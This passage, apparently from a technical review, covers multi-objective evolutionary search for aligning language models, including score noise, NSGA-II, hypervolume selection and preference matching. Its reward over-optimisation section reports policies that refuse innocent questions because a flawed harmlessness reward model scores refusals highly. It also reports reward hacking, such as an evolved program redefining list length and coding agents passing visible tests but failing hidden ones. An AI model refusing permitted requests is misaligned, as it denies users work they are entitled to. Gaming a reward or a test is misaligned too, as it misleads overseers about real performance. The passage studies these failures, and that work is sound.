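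Checking beforehand whether two objectives conflict enough to justify a search also takes little compute. Lee and colleagues scored responses from a model not yet trained on either objective and counted how often two reward models ranked a pair of responses in the same order. Chance agreement would be 50%. The reward models for helpfulness and harmlessness agreed on 26% of pairs, which indicates a strong conflict. Those for the quality and faithfulness of summaries agreed on about 44%, which leaves little trade-off to search for. With a different quality model, also at about 44%, their own method collapsed to a single point, and even separate training for each preference vector produced only a slight spread.

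### Noise and lucky candidates

A policy's score depends on which prompts the program happens to sample. Suppose a policy gives a harmless response to 90% of all prompts. On a sample of 256, the standard error of its pass rate, which is the typical size of the random error, is

√(0.90 × 0.10 / 256) ≈ 0.019.

If all 32 candidates have the same true pass rate of 0.90, the highest measured pass rate should be about 0.039 too high, because the highest of 32 independent draws from a normal distribution lies on average about 2.07 standard deviations above the mean. The program would then report 0.94 for a policy whose true pass rate is 0.90.

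The error grows if the search keeps the best scores from all generations. Over 50 generations there are 1,600 scores, and the top one would be about 0.06 too high. EvoPref's archive may have this problem because the published algorithm scores only the current population. An archived adapter apparently keeps its original score until a new adapter dominates it.

Selection favours high scores, which are partly luck, so a front built from noisy scores is biased upwards. *Performance Metrics for Multi-Objective Optimisation Algorithms Under Noise* (Branke, 2023) distinguishes three errors: a good candidate may be left off the front, a dominated one may appear on it, and a user may choose a policy with lucky scores over a better one.

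Branke also shows that noise can make a front look better on the usual measures. One of them, R2, averages the value of the best available solution over many possible user preferences; in his example, lower is better. As he increased the noise in the scores from 0.01 to 0.2, R2 appeared to improve from 12.7 to 7.1. When he used the noisy scores only to choose each user's solution and counted that solution's true value, the result got slightly worse, from 13.0 to 13.4. He left a similar correction for hypervolume to future work, but hypervolume computed from noisy scores should have the same bias.

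*Quantum Control Experiments as a Testbed for Evolutionary Multi-Objective Algorithms* (2011) reports simulated physics experiments in which the front found at higher noise levels looked reasonable but consisted of lucky outliers. Evaluating the same solutions again did not reproduce it.

### Shared prompts, fresh prompts and re-scoring

Scoring every candidate in a generation on the same prompts removes score differences caused by one batch being easier than another. Suppose two policies both have a pass rate of 0.90 and disagree on only 5% of prompts. The standard error of their score difference is 0.014 with shared prompts and 0.027 with separate ones. If all 32 candidates are this similar, the highest score exceeds the group average by about 0.020 by chance with shared prompts, compared with 0.039 with separate ones.

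If the search used the same prompts for all 50 generations, it would gradually adapt to them. Drawing fresh prompts for each generation prevents this, but it makes scores from different generations hard to compare, because an old candidate may have scored high because its prompts were easy.

Kong and colleagues deal with this by re-scoring parents alongside their children on each new batch. With 32 parents and 32 children, this roughly doubles the number of responses. They prove that the probability of an inferior candidate surviving T generations by luck is at most ρᵀ, for some ρ below 1. The bound is more useful the further ρ is below 1. With shared prompts as above, a candidate whose true pass rate is 0.02 lower than a rival's outscores the rival on about 8% of batches, so it will almost never win five times running. If the gap is only 0.002, it wins on 44% of batches and wins five times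 running about 2% of the time. Re-scoring therefore removes clearly inferior candidates quickly and nearly equal ones slowly, which is probably acceptable.

Two older results suggest that re-scoring can also do harm. *Runtime Analyses of Multi-Objective Evolutionary Algorithms in the Presence of Noise* (2023) proves that a simple algorithm finds the whole front of a standard test problem about as fast with slight noise as without it, but only if it scores each solution once and keeps that score. This result transfers poorly to language models, because every possible solution to the test problem is on the front, so a lucky score cannot promote an inferior one. The quantum control simulations are stronger evidence, since the procedures that re-evaluated parents mostly produced worse fronts. A likely reason is that a good parent has to survive selection in every batch, and one unlucky score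 can eliminate it. Averaging a survivor's scores over its lifetime, each measured relative to the rest of its batch, would reduce the risk of keeping an inferior solution through a lucky score or losing a good one through an unlucky score, and would halve the random error after four generations.

Even with these precautions, the last generation's scores are too high because the search used them to choose the winners. Scoring the final policies on prompts held out from selection corrects this. Running 32 finalists on 2,000 such prompts takes 64,000 responses, about 16% of the compute used in the search, and reduces the standard error of a 0.90 pass rate to 0.007. The new scores are unbiased as long as nobody uses them for further selection.

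### Reward over-optimisation

Using more prompts does not correct errors in the reward model. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, explains that developers train against a proxy because human preferences are expensive to collect, noisy and hard to observe, and because qualities such as truthfulness have no simple algorithmic definition. Over-optimisation happens when training keeps raising the proxy score while the quality it stands for stalls or falls.

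The KL penalty from the background section determines how much a given error matters. The policy that best balances reward against the penalty gives each response the probability

π(y|x) ∝ π₀(y|x) · exp( r(x, y) / β ).

With a KL penalty of weight β, a response that the reward model scores one point too high becomes exp(1/β) times as likely relative to the others. The factor is 2.7 when β is 1, 148 when β is 0.2 and about 22,000 when β is 0.1. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) shows more generally that the effect of proxy error grows exponentially as the penalty weakens. EvoPref's objectives include no KL term, so only small mutations and a limited number of generations keep its policies close to the original model.

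Selection also favours policies that the reward model overrates. If the reward model's errors vary between candidates with a standard deviation of 0.02, the winner among 32 equally good candidates will be overrated by about 0.04, however many prompts the program uses. Ties aside, the candidate with the highest score on any single objective cannot be dominated, however badly it scores on the others, so a flaw in one reward model is enough to put a policy at the end of the front.

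Lee and colleagues found a flaw of this kind in a harmlessness model trained on Anthropic's HH-RLHF data. Policies trained with a high weight on harmlessness refused innocent questions, including one about the health benefits of yogurt. The reward model gave these refusals high scores, while a second harmlessness model penalised them. For every method they tested, the flaw affected the half of the front where harmlessness had more weight. It did not appear on BeaverTails, a dataset of harmful prompts that a model should refuse.

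A reward model can also become less reliable as a search proceeds. *EvoRS* (2026) cites evidence that a reward model that is accurate on a fixed set of responses may not give a useful signal once the policy has changed, because it must then distinguish between the new policy's responses to the same prompt. Developers should therefore check a reward model on responses from late generations of the search.

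Averaging several reward models for the same objective is one partial remedy, because their separate errors partly cancel. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* explains mathematically why this works. Using one reward model for helpfulness and another for harmlessness doesn't give this protection, because each objective still depends on a single reward model.

### Do evolution strategies exploit rewards less?

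In the brevity experiment by Qiu and colleagues, GRPO sometimes hacked the reward and evolution strategies (ES) did not. This is the main evidence that ES is less prone to reward hacking than reinforcement learning. Besides the argument about neighbouring models, Qiu and colleagues suggest, without testing it, that reinforcement learning samples at every token and so has more chances to find a single rewarding trick. The reward was a formula, not a learned model, so the experiment did not directly test the effect of errors in reward models. Abdi and colleagues criticise the wider study for relying mostly on one dataset and for not thoroughly examining how the models degrade during continued training.

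Research on other kinds of search gives little reason to expect evolutionary search over policies to avoid reward hacking. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) collects unexpected solutions found by learning and by evolution. Because similar exploits recur, it concludes that reward hacking is not specific to any one algorithm. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes reward hacking as a frequent failure in AlphaEvolve, an evolutionary system in which a language model rewrites programs. One evolved program created a new list type with its own definition of length. A separate AI critic caught many common hacks before the search began, but others still emerged. In *SpecBench* (2026), coding agents with nearly identical scores on visible tests differed widely on hidden tests, and changing the search strategy changed the form of the hacking but did not eliminate it.

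These systems search over programs, and a language model can invent cleverer exploits than random noise can produce, so they do not refute the result for ES. But that result probably doesn't extend to searches for a front. The argument about neighbours relies on an ES step averaging over many perturbed models. A genetic algorithm keeps an individual child for its own score, so it lacks that protection. The argument also covers only narrow exploits. A policy that refuses too many questions probably has neighbours that do the same, so even an ES could drift towards refusal.

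A fairer test would use a setup from Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2023), which *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) adopts for gradient-based training. A large "gold" reward model stands in for human judgement and labels pairs of responses. The researchers train a smaller proxy on those labels, optimise the policy against the proxy, and then score the policy with the gold model. A study could run ES, a genetic algorithm and GRPO against the same proxy and compare their gold scores at equal proxy scores to see which exploits the proxy most. None of the studies discussed here reports this comparison.

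### What different judges can show

Scoring the final policies with the training reward model on new prompts shows whether the search succeeded in optimising that model's scores. It cannot detect over-optimisation, because the reward model's errors affect both the search and the test.

Re-scoring responses with a different reward model can show whether the gains depend on peculiarities of the one used in training. Lee and colleagues did this with existing responses from several gradient-based methods. Their own method stayed ahead, but the front of Rewards-in-Context, which fine-tunes a model to produce responses with requested reward scores, collapsed on both datasets. Scoring with only the original reward models would not have revealed this. However, reward models trained on similar data may share errors, so agreement between them is weaker evidence than it looks.

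Only human raters can show whether people prefer the responses. When evaluating a Pareto front, they should also judge whether a policy chosen for a user who values harmlessness suits that user better than a policy from the other end of the front. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that their scorers measure alignment imperfectly and that human evaluation was beyond the scope of their study.

### Cheaper scoring

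A search can avoid most of its computation by scoring candidates on fewer prompts and estimating their scores on the rest. Mencattini, Minut and colleagues (2025) did this in *MERGE³* for evolutionary merging, which combines the weights of existing models. They estimate that an earlier search with 1,000 trials used about 4 × 10¹⁸ arithmetic operations for scoring, and that the whole search would take over a month on one consumer graphics card. Their method reduced the computation needed for scoring about 50-fold.

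They first draw a small random subset of the test questions, which worked as well as more elaborate ways of choosing it. They then apply item response theory, a statistical method developed for exams. It models the probability that a model answers question i correctly as

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp( bᵢ − aᵢ · g )),

where g lists the model's abilities, aᵢ describes which abilities the question requires, and bᵢ is its difficulty. Public test results for many models supply aᵢ and bᵢ. The original models answer the full set of questions once, which gives their abilities g₁ and g₂. The key assumption is that a merged model has abilities λ₁g₁ + λ₂g₂, so its few answers only have to determine λ₁ and λ₂.

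The basic estimate of accuracy combines the observed answers with predictions for the remaining questions, each weighted by its share of the full set. If a merged model answers 20 of 1,000 questions and gets 70% right, and its predicted accuracy on the other 980 is 62%, the estimate is 0.02 × 0.70 + 0.98 × 0.62, or about 62.2%. This estimate depends almost entirely on the predictions, while a second version gives the observed answers more weight.

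On five benchmarks, these estimates had lower errors than the same kind of estimate made without the assumption about merging. In a test on Japanese math problems, a search using 2% of the data produced a model competitive with one evolved on the full set. Mencattini and colleagues acknowledge that merging sometimes makes models interfere with each other, which a linear rule cannot capture, but argue that only merges that improve performance matter for the search.

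The method would need changes before it could score candidates for alignment. It models answers as right or wrong, whereas reward models often give graded scores. It also suits candidates that combine known models better than candidates made by mutation, whose abilities may not be a combination of those models' abilities.

A more general approach is to fit a surrogate, a statistical model that predicts a candidate's scores from its description. *Parallel Bayesian Optimization of Multiple Noisy Objectives with Expected Hypervolume Improvement* (2021) discusses using a surrogate's smoothed predictions, instead of raw noisy scores, to decide which tested candidates belong on the front. This reduces the influence of lucky scores, but the surrogate's fit then limits the front's accuracy. Predicting scores from millions of adapter weights is probably unrealistic, so surrogates seem better suited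 to searches over a few mixing coefficients or singular values. Guo and colleagues name surrogates as one way to extend EvoPref to models with 70 billion weights or more, but have not tested this.

Selection will favour candidates that either a surrogate or a reward model overrates. The surrogate's errors are easier to correct, because the program can run the finalists on a full set of held-out prompts and replace the predicted scores with measured ones.

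## Selecting a Pareto front from the scored candidates

Once every candidate has an objective vector, the program selects the parents of the next generation. Discarding the dominated candidates often leaves too many. Each extra parent uses compute, particularly in a search that scores parents again on fresh prompts, so developers fix the number of parents in advance. Selection rules differ mainly in which non-dominated candidates they discard when too many remain.

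The five invented policies from the background section show the differences. From most helpful to most harmless, the front consists of A (0.90, 0.30), C (0.80, 0.42), B (0.55, 0.55) and D (0.30, 0.90). The fifth policy, E (0.50, 0.50), is not on the front because B dominates it. Suppose there is room for three policies.

### Non-dominated sorting and crowding distance

The most widely used method is NSGA-II (non-dominated sorting genetic algorithm II), which Deb, Pratap and colleagues introduced in *A Fast and Elitist Multiobjective Genetic Algorithm* (2002). It pools the parents with their children, so a good parent can survive into the next generation, and sorts the pool into layers. The top layer contains every candidate that no other candidate dominates. Each later layer contains the candidates that become non-dominated once the layers above it are removed.

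To find the layers quickly, the program records, for each candidate, how many others dominate it and which ones it dominates. A, B, C and D have a count of zero and form the top layer. The program then subtracts one from a candidate's count for each top-layer member that dominates it. Only B dominates E, so E's count drops from one to zero and E enters the next layer. Comparing all 2,016 pairs in a pool of 64 candidates takes almost no time relative to generating responses.

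NSGA-II fills the available places layer by layer. When a whole layer doesn't fit, it keeps the candidates with the largest crowding distances, which measure the gap between each candidate's neighbours. For each objective, it sorts the layer by score, subtracts the score just below each candidate's from the score just above it, and divides by the range of scores in the layer. A candidate's crowding distance is the sum of these values over all objectives. Candidates with the highest or lowest score on any objective get an infinite distance.

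In the example, both ranges are 0.60. C lies between A and B, and B lies between C and D, so

crowding distance of C = (0.90 − 0.55)/0.60 + (0.55 − 0.30)/0.60 = 1.00,

crowding distance of B = (0.80 − 0.30)/0.60 + (0.90 − 0.42)/0.60 = 1.63.

NSGA-II keeps A, D and B. It drops C, even though C had the highest plain average of all five, because the algorithm compares candidates within a layer only by their spacing.

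Layers and crowding distance also determine which candidates reproduce. The program draws two candidates at random and picks the one from the better layer or, if they share a layer, the one with the larger crowding distance. Candidates in thinly covered parts of the front therefore produce more children. Deb and colleagues found that, on most of their test problems, their algorithm produced a better spread of solutions and came closer to the true front than two rival methods of the time.

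Because the ends of the front have infinite crowding distance, selection can keep a useless policy over a useful one. Suppose the search produces a policy Z that refuses almost every request and scores 0.05 on helpfulness and 0.91 on harmlessness. Z replaces D as the end of the front because it scores 0.01 higher on harmlessness, which is less than the typical random error on 256 prompts. D's crowding distance becomes 1.18 and B's 1.38, so the program keeps A, Z and B and drops D, a cautious policy that some users would want.

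A minimum score prevents this. Deb and colleagues also modified the definition of dominance to handle constraints. A candidate that meets them dominates any candidate that doesn't, and between two that fail, the one with the smaller violation dominates. With a minimum of 0.20 on helpfulness, Z would rank behind even E.

*Why Popular MOEAs Are Popular* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes another weakness of the original NSGA-II, a multi-objective evolutionary algorithm (MOEA). It calculates the crowding distances once and then removes as many candidates as necessary, although each removal widens the gap around the neighbours. If eleven policies are spaced evenly along a straight front and only six can be kept, the nine inner policies all have the same crowding distance, so the program might remove five in a row and leave a gap six times the original spacing. Kukkonen and Deb (2006)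 proposed updating the distances after every removal, which limits the gaps in this example to three times the original spacing.

### Hypervolume contribution

Crowding distance takes no account of how good a candidate's scores are. SMS-EMOA, which Beume, Naujoks and Emmerich (2007), in *SMS-EMOA*, introduced, instead selects by hypervolume. It sorts the pool into layers as NSGA-II does, but within the last layer it removes the candidate whose absence reduces the hypervolume least. The contribution of candidate x to a set S is

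HV(S) − HV(S without x).

With two objectives, the hypervolume can be calculated by adding up strips. Measured from (0, 0), A covers 0.90 × 0.30 = 0.27. C adds 0.80 × 0.12 = 0.096 above that, B adds 0.55 × 0.13 = 0.0715, and D adds 0.30 × 0.35 = 0.105, for a total of 0.5425. Each candidate's contribution is the hypervolume that would be lost by removing it alone, which is 0.105 for D, 0.0325 for B, and 0.030 each for A and C. SMS-EMOA would therefore remove A or C at random. With the reference point at (−0.1, −0.1), as Kong and colleagues set it, A contributes more than C, so SMS-EMOA would remove C.

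SMS-EMOA produces one child at a time and then removes one candidate. As long as the scores don't change, the hypervolume can never fall, because removing the new child would restore the old set. This guarantee is useful, but producing one child at a time suits language models poorly. If the program draws fresh prompts and rescores the parents each time, it must score 33 policies per child with a population of 32. A method that produces 32 children at once scores 64 policies per generation, or two per child. Keeping the old scores avoids the rescoring, but then policies that scored well by luck stay in the population.

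### Greedy hypervolume selection

Kong and colleagues use hypervolume in the opposite direction, starting with an empty set. In each round, the program adds the non-dominated candidate that most increases the set's hypervolume.

The greedy rule picks C first because it covers an area of 0.336 measured from (0, 0), compared with 0.3025 for B and 0.27 each for A and D. It picks D next because D adds 0.144, compared with 0.0715 for B and 0.030 for A. B takes the last place because it adds 0.0325, compared with 0.030 for A. The rule therefore drops A, the most helpful policy.

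The resulting hypervolume is 0.5125. The set that NSGA-II chose (A, B and D) has the same hypervolume because A and C contribute equally. The choice between A and C matters only to users. For example, someone with the preference vector (0.8, 0.2) gets a weighted sum of 0.72 from C but would have got 0.78 from A.

The choice between A and B is also sensitive to the reference point. If the reference point moves to −s on both objectives, A's contribution in the last round becomes 0.10 × (0.30 + s), while B's stays at 0.0325. A shift of just over 0.025 therefore reverses the choice. At −0.1, the greedy rule keeps C, D and A, and drops B. A developer who wants to keep the ends of the front should place the reference point well below the worst scores.

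Checking every set would find the best hypervolume, but there are about 1.8 × 10¹⁸ ways to choose 32 candidates from 64. The greedy rule needs only 32 rounds, and Kong and colleagues state that it always reaches at least 1 − 1/e, or 63%, of the best possible hypervolume. This is because a candidate's contribution can only shrink as the set grows. Suppose there are k places and the current set's hypervolume is G below the best. Adding all k members of the best set would close this gap, so at least one of them must close at least G/k by itself. Each round therefore leaves at most a fraction 1 − 1/k of the gap, and k rounds leave at most (1 − 1/k)ᵏ, which is always below 1/e. In practice the result is often much closer to the best. For example, measured from (−0.1, −0.1), the greedy set of three has a hypervolume of 0.7000 and the best set of three has 0.7025.

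That small shortfall also contradicts Kong and colleagues' claim that, on any one batch of prompts, the set they retain never has a lower hypervolume than the set before it. Suppose the old population is A, B and D, with a hypervolume of 0.7025, and C is the only useful child. The greedy rule builds the set C, D and A, with a hypervolume of 0.7000. Keeping whichever set has the higher hypervolume would prevent this loss, but the published algorithm has no such step.

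Kong and colleagues object to crowding distance because it has no direct relationship to hypervolume. This is true, but in the last example crowding distance chooses the set with the higher hypervolume. Their objection to scoring candidates only once by hypervolume is stronger. Suppose the search also finds a near-copy of C at (0.79, 0.43). If candidates were ranked by the area each covers alone, C and its copy would take the top two places. Under the greedy rule, once the copy is in the set, C adds only 0.0042 to the hypervolume, measured from (0, 0). The section on Evolutionary Soups takes up the empirical question of whether the greedy rule gives better results than NSGA-II on language models.

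### One place for each preference

MOEA/D (multi-objective evolutionary algorithm based on decomposition) divides the problem into many single-objective problems. Developers choose a spread of preference vectors, and the algorithm keeps the candidate with the best scalarised score for each vector. It selects parents from candidates with similar vectors, then compares each child with the candidates kept for a few neighbouring vectors and replaces those that the child beats. Guo and colleagues use MOEA/D with 32 evenly spread vectors as a baseline for EvoPref.

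They scalarise with the Tchebyshev distance, which is the largest weighted shortfall across the objectives, measured from the best attainable score on each. Smaller is better. In the example, the best score on both objectives is 0.90. For the weight vector (0.5, 0.5), B falls short by 0.35 on both objectives, which gives a distance of 0.175, while C falls short by 0.48 on harmlessness, which gives 0.24. B therefore wins for this vector. C wins for (0.8, 0.2) and D for (0.2, 0.8), so the selected candidates are B, C and D. Weighted sums with the same vectors would select A, C and D.

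The selection therefore depends on the choice of vectors and formula. Users state preference vectors, so a developer who knows roughly which ones to expect can reserve places for them. But evenly spread vectors need not produce evenly spread policies. With eleven vectors from (1, 0) to (0, 1) in steps of 0.1, D takes four places, C three, and A and B two each. The seven duplicates add nothing to the search until better children replace them.

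### Grid archives

The methods above can all lose a policy that later proves useful. An archive stores good candidates outside the population, and a grid keeps them spread out. One early example is Knowles and Corne's Pareto-archived evolution strategy (PAES), which Deb and colleagues compared with NSGA-II. PAES keeps one parent and one child at a time. If neither dominates the other and the child dominates nothing in the archive, PAES accepts the child if it falls in one of the grid cells with the fewest archived candidates.

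Guo and colleagues use a simpler design that stores at most one policy per cell. A new policy enters if its cell is empty or if it dominates the current occupant. With ten divisions per objective, A, C and D each have a cell to themselves, while B and E share the cell from 0.5 to 0.6 on both objectives. B dominates E, so B ends up in that cell whichever arrives first, and the archive ends up with the whole front.

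Within a cell, the order in which policies arrive can affect which one is kept. A new policy at (0.59, 0.54) does not dominate B, so B stays, although the new policy gains four times as much helpfulness as it loses in harmlessness. The rule also does not compare policies in different cells. A policy at (0.49, 0.49) would fall into a different cell from B and stay there, although B dominates it. The archive can therefore contain policies that no user should choose, so developers should run one more round of non-dominated sorting before offering the archive to users.

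The cells also limit how much of a front the archive can store. If one cell is a step higher than another on every objective, any policy in it dominates any policy in the lower cell. A set of non-dominated policies can therefore occupy only one cell on each diagonal of the grid, or at most 19 of 100 cells with two objectives and 271 of 1,000 with three.

Strict limits on archive size seem unnecessary when the candidates are adapters. Hu and colleagues report a 35-megabyte adapter for GPT-3. At that size, all 1,600 candidates from 50 generations of 32 would take up 56 gigabytes. A program could keep them all and choose the final set after the search, provided that it scores the finalists again to remove any that scored well by luck.

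### Why dominance alone may not be enough

Some theoretical results from runtime analysis suggest that the rules for spreading candidates out are more than a minor improvement. Runtime analysis is the study of how many candidates an algorithm has to score before it reaches a goal. In the results below, each candidate is a string of n bits, mutation flips some of the bits at random, and researchers study how the number of scored candidates grows with n.

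Guo and colleagues base their case for diversity rules on a 2025 paper by Dang, Opris and Sudholt, *Why Dominance Is Not Enough*. According to Li and colleagues, the paper constructs a two-objective problem in which almost no bit string dominates another and the Pareto front has only two points. The paper proves that any algorithm that selects by dominance alone, with mutation and crossover that treat zeros and ones alike, almost certainly needs exponential time on this problem. NSGA-II and SMS-EMOA need quadratic time on average.

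This is probably because an algorithm that relies on dominance has little basis for discarding candidates when almost none dominates another, so its population drifts through a huge number of mediocre strings. Crowding distance still gives priority to candidates at the ends of the front, so the search can keep building on the best scores it has found for each objective.

An earlier paper by the same three researchers, *Illustrating the Efficiency of Popular Evolutionary Multi-Objective Algorithms Using Runtime Analysis* (2024), proved a similar gap on another constructed problem, but the better algorithms also needed a rule against duplicates there. Li and colleagues criticise both results for covering only the task of finding the whole front, and only on newly designed problems. They instead studied LargeFront, an established test problem in which every string is Pareto optimal and the front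 has exponentially many points. The goal was to come within a small distance of every point on the front.

In LargeFront, the first half of the string determines the approximate trade-off, and the second half makes tiny adjustments to trade-offs in the middle of the front. An algorithm that keeps every non-dominated string fills up with near-copies from the middle, so it seldom picks a parent near the ends. Horoba and Neumann proved in 2009 that such an algorithm almost certainly needs exponential time. Li and colleagues proved that SMS-EMOA, and NSGA-II with updated crowding distances, need on the order of n² log n scorings. Both algorithms keep at least one string for each approximate trade-off if the population is large enough. Strings of 36 bits have 19 approximate trade-offs, and the proofs require populations of at least 19 for SMS-EMOA and 27 for NSGA-II.

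Searching over language models more closely resembles this second problem. Average reward-model scores are continuous and almost never tie, so a search that kept every non-dominated policy would also fill up with policies whose scores differ only in the third decimal place. This is a good reason to use some diversity rule.

This is still an analogy. The theorems describe strings of bits with exact scores, whereas an adapter has millions of real-valued weights and its scores contain noise and reward-model error. The theorems also describe behavior as n grows without limit, and a search limited to 1,600 candidates may end long before the difference between quadratic and exponential growth appears. They compare evolutionary algorithms only with each other, so they don't support choosing evolution over gradient-based training. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that their theoretical analysis is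 motivation and not a formal guarantee, but they also describe the drop in EvoPref's results when crowding distance is removed as direct validation of the theorem. That experiment can show that crowding distance helped on the one model tested, but it cannot validate a theorem about bit strings.

### More than two objectives

Dominance becomes less informative with each added objective, because a candidate must do at least as well as another on every objective to dominate it. If scores are independent, the chance that one of two candidates dominates the other is 2/2ᵐ for m objectives. The table shows the effect on a pool of 32 parents and 32 children with random scores, and how many cells a front can pass through in a grid with ten divisions per objective.

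| Objectives | Chance that one of two candidates dominates the other | Average number non-dominated out of 64 | Most grid cells a front can occupy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 5 | 19 |
| 3 | 25% | 12 | 271 |
| 4 | 12.5% | 22 | 3,439 |
| 5 | 6.3% | 33 | 40,951 |

With five objectives, the top layer alone usually fills all 32 places, so nearly every selection depends on the diversity rule rather than on dominance. A population of 32 can also cover at most 12% of the front's cells with three objectives and less than 1% with four. Dominance probably rules out even fewer candidates in real pools than in these random ones, because earlier rounds of selection have already removed the candidates that were easy to dominate. Conflict between objectives has the same effect as adding more of them. The reward models for helpfulness and harmlessness that Lee and colleagues tested agreed on 26% of response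 pairs, about the rate at which three independent objectives would all agree.

Noise in the scores makes the problem worse. Suppose developers add honesty as a third objective, and B and E are equally honest. Random error will give E a higher honesty score than B about half the time. E then counts as non-dominated, even though B is better on the other two objectives.

With three objectives, crowding distance can make an isolated candidate look crowded, because its neighbours on one objective may be far away on the others. With two, a candidate has the same neighbours in both sorted lists, because sorting a front by helpfulness gives the reverse of sorting it by harmlessness. For example, six specialised policies might each score 0.90 on one objective, 0.20 on another and either 0.49 or 0.51 on the third, so that every objective has one specialist at 0.49 and one at 0.51. A seventh policy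 scores 0.50 on all three. Nothing dominates it, and it differs from every specialist by at least 0.30 on two objectives. But its neighbours in each list are at 0.49 and 0.51, so its crowding distance is only 3 × 0.02/0.70, or about 0.09, the lowest of the seven. NSGA-II would therefore drop the only balanced policy first. The greedy hypervolume rule would choose it first, because it covers a volume of 0.125 from (0, 0, 0) and each specialist covers about 0.09.

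Runtime analysis confirms that the problem can be severe. OneMinMax is a simple test problem whose two objectives are the number of zeros and the number of ones in a string. *Mathematical Runtime Analysis for the Non-Dominated Sorting Genetic Algorithm II (NSGA-II)* (2021) proves that NSGA-II finds the whole front quickly if the population is about four times the size of the front. For 100 bits and a population of 404, it takes at most about 4,800 generations on average. Zheng and Doerr (2022), in *Runtime Analysis for the NSGA-II*, proved that with three or more objectives, NSGA-II needs exponential time on the same problem, even with a large population, because selection keeps losing a constant fraction of the front.

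EvoPref selects by crowding distance and has three objectives, so if the theorem of Dang, Opris and Sudholt counts as support for its design, Zheng and Doerr's theorem counts as a warning. Both theorems are about bit strings, and neither shows how EvoPref behaves. Zheng and Doerr also required finding the whole front, which is harder than finding most of it.

A larger population is the obvious way to improve thin coverage, but it takes more computation. According to *Speeding Up the NSGA-II With a Simple Tie-Breaking Rule* (2024), all proven upper bounds on the running time of NSGA-II grow in proportion to the population size, and in some settings researchers have proved that the actual running time does too. In many single-objective algorithms, by contrast, a moderately larger population needs fewer generations, which offsets the extra computation in each one.

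NSGA-III, a later version of NSGA-II, replaces crowding distance with a set of reference directions spread across the objective space. It assigns each candidate to the nearest direction and fills the next place from the direction with the fewest survivors. In *Towards a Rigorous Understanding of the Population Dynamics of the NSGA-III*, Opris describes it as particularly effective with more than three objectives, though theoretical understanding of it is still limited. NSGA-III spreads the survivors more sensibly than crowding distance does, but 32 policies still cover very little of a front with five objectives.

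Developers can reduce the number of objectives by treating some qualities as constraints. This works for qualities that need only stay above a minimum, such as the general knowledge that long runs of an evolution strategy can erode. Developers then need to compare candidates for dominance only on the objectives that users want to trade against each other.

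## Picking the policy closest to a stated preference

After the search ends, finding a policy for a user takes only a few multiplications per candidate. Deciding what "closest" means is harder, because the several formulas in use can return different policies for the same preference vector.

### Four measures of closeness

Write wₖ for the user's weight on objective k, rₖ for a candidate's score on it, and r*ₖ for the best attainable score. The best attainable scores together form the ideal point. The four measures are

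weighted sum = Σ wₖrₖ,

Tchebyshev distance = maxₖ wₖ(r*ₖ − rₖ),

Euclidean distance = √( Σ (r*ₖ − rₖ)² ),

angle = arccos( Σ wₖrₖ / (‖w‖ · ‖r‖) ),

where ‖w‖ and ‖r‖ are the lengths of the two vectors. The best match has the highest weighted sum, or the lowest value on whichever of the other measures the developer uses. The table applies them to the four policies on the example front, with equal weights and an ideal point of (0.90, 0.90).

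| Candidate | Weighted sum | Tchebyshev distance | Euclidean distance | Angle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (0.90, 0.30) | 0.60 | 0.300 | 0.600 | 26.6° |
| C (0.80, 0.42) | 0.61 | 0.240 | 0.490 | 17.3° |
| B (0.55, 0.55) | 0.55 | 0.175 | 0.495 | 0° |
| D (0.30, 0.90) | 0.60 | 0.300 | 0.600 | 26.6° |

The weighted sum and the Euclidean distance select C, the latter very narrowly. The Tchebyshev distance and the angle select B.

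The first three measures differ in how they treat a large shortfall. C falls short of the ideal by 0.10 on helpfulness and 0.48 on harmlessness, while B falls short by 0.35 on both. Ranking by weighted sum is the same as ranking by total weighted shortfall, so C's small shortfall on helpfulness makes up for its large one on harmlessness. The Tchebyshev distance counts only the larger weighted shortfall, which favours B. The Euclidean distance squares the shortfalls before adding them, so its results usually lie between the other two.

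As written, the Euclidean distance does not include the user's weights, so it would select C for every user. A program can account for preferences by multiplying each shortfall by its weight before squaring. With equal weights, this halves every distance and leaves the order unchanged.

The angle has more serious problems. It compares only the proportions of the scores, so E, at (0.50, 0.50), matches equal weights as perfectly as B does, although B dominates it. A user with the vector (1, 0) would get a policy at (0.90, 0.20) rather than A, because the ideal match for that vector has a harmlessness score of zero. Removing dominated candidates first prevents both errors. But the angle also depends on where each scale has its zero, and reward models have no natural zero. With the vector (0.6, 0.4), the angle selects C, but if a developer subtracts 0.30 from every score, it selects B, even though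 the policies have not changed. The other three measures select the same policy after such a shift if the ideal point shifts too. The angle therefore seems a poor choice for reward-model scores.

### What a weight means under each measure

The next table shows which candidate each measure selects as the weight on helpfulness rises from 0 to 1. It uses the weighted Euclidean distance.

| Measure | D | B | C | A |
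|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | below 0.49 | never | 0.49 to 0.55 | above 0.55 |
| Tchebyshev distance | below 0.37 | 0.37 to 0.58 | 0.58 to 0.86 | above 0.86 |
| Euclidean distance | below 0.42 | 0.42 to 0.49 | 0.49 to 0.78 | above 0.78 |
| Angle | below 0.38 | 0.38 to 0.58 | 0.58 to 0.70 | above 0.70 |

No weighting makes the weighted sum select B. With a weight of w on helpfulness, B always scores 0.55. C scores 0.42 + 0.38w, which is higher if w is above 0.35, and D scores 0.90 − 0.60w, which is higher if w is below 0.58. Every w meets at least one of these conditions. The cause is a dent in the front around B, which also affects gradient-based methods that train on weighted sums.

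The weighted sum also gives the extreme policies to most users. Someone who puts 60% of the weight on helpfulness gets A, just like someone who puts 100% on it. This is correct if the weights are exchange rates. A user with the vector (0.8, 0.2) is then willing to give up as much as four points of harmlessness for one point of helpfulness, at any level of either. Under the Tchebyshev distance, the same vector means that a shortfall of 0.4 on harmlessness is as bad as a shortfall of 0.1 on helpfulness. A user who has thought only about "importance" hasn't considered either interpretation, so developers should at least explain which one they will use.

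Gu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *ParetoHqD*, criticise the weighted sum because it can give equal values to samples with very different trade-offs, as it does to A and D here. They represent a preference as a ray that starts at the ideal point and passes through the point

W = r_min + w ⊙ (r_max − r_min),

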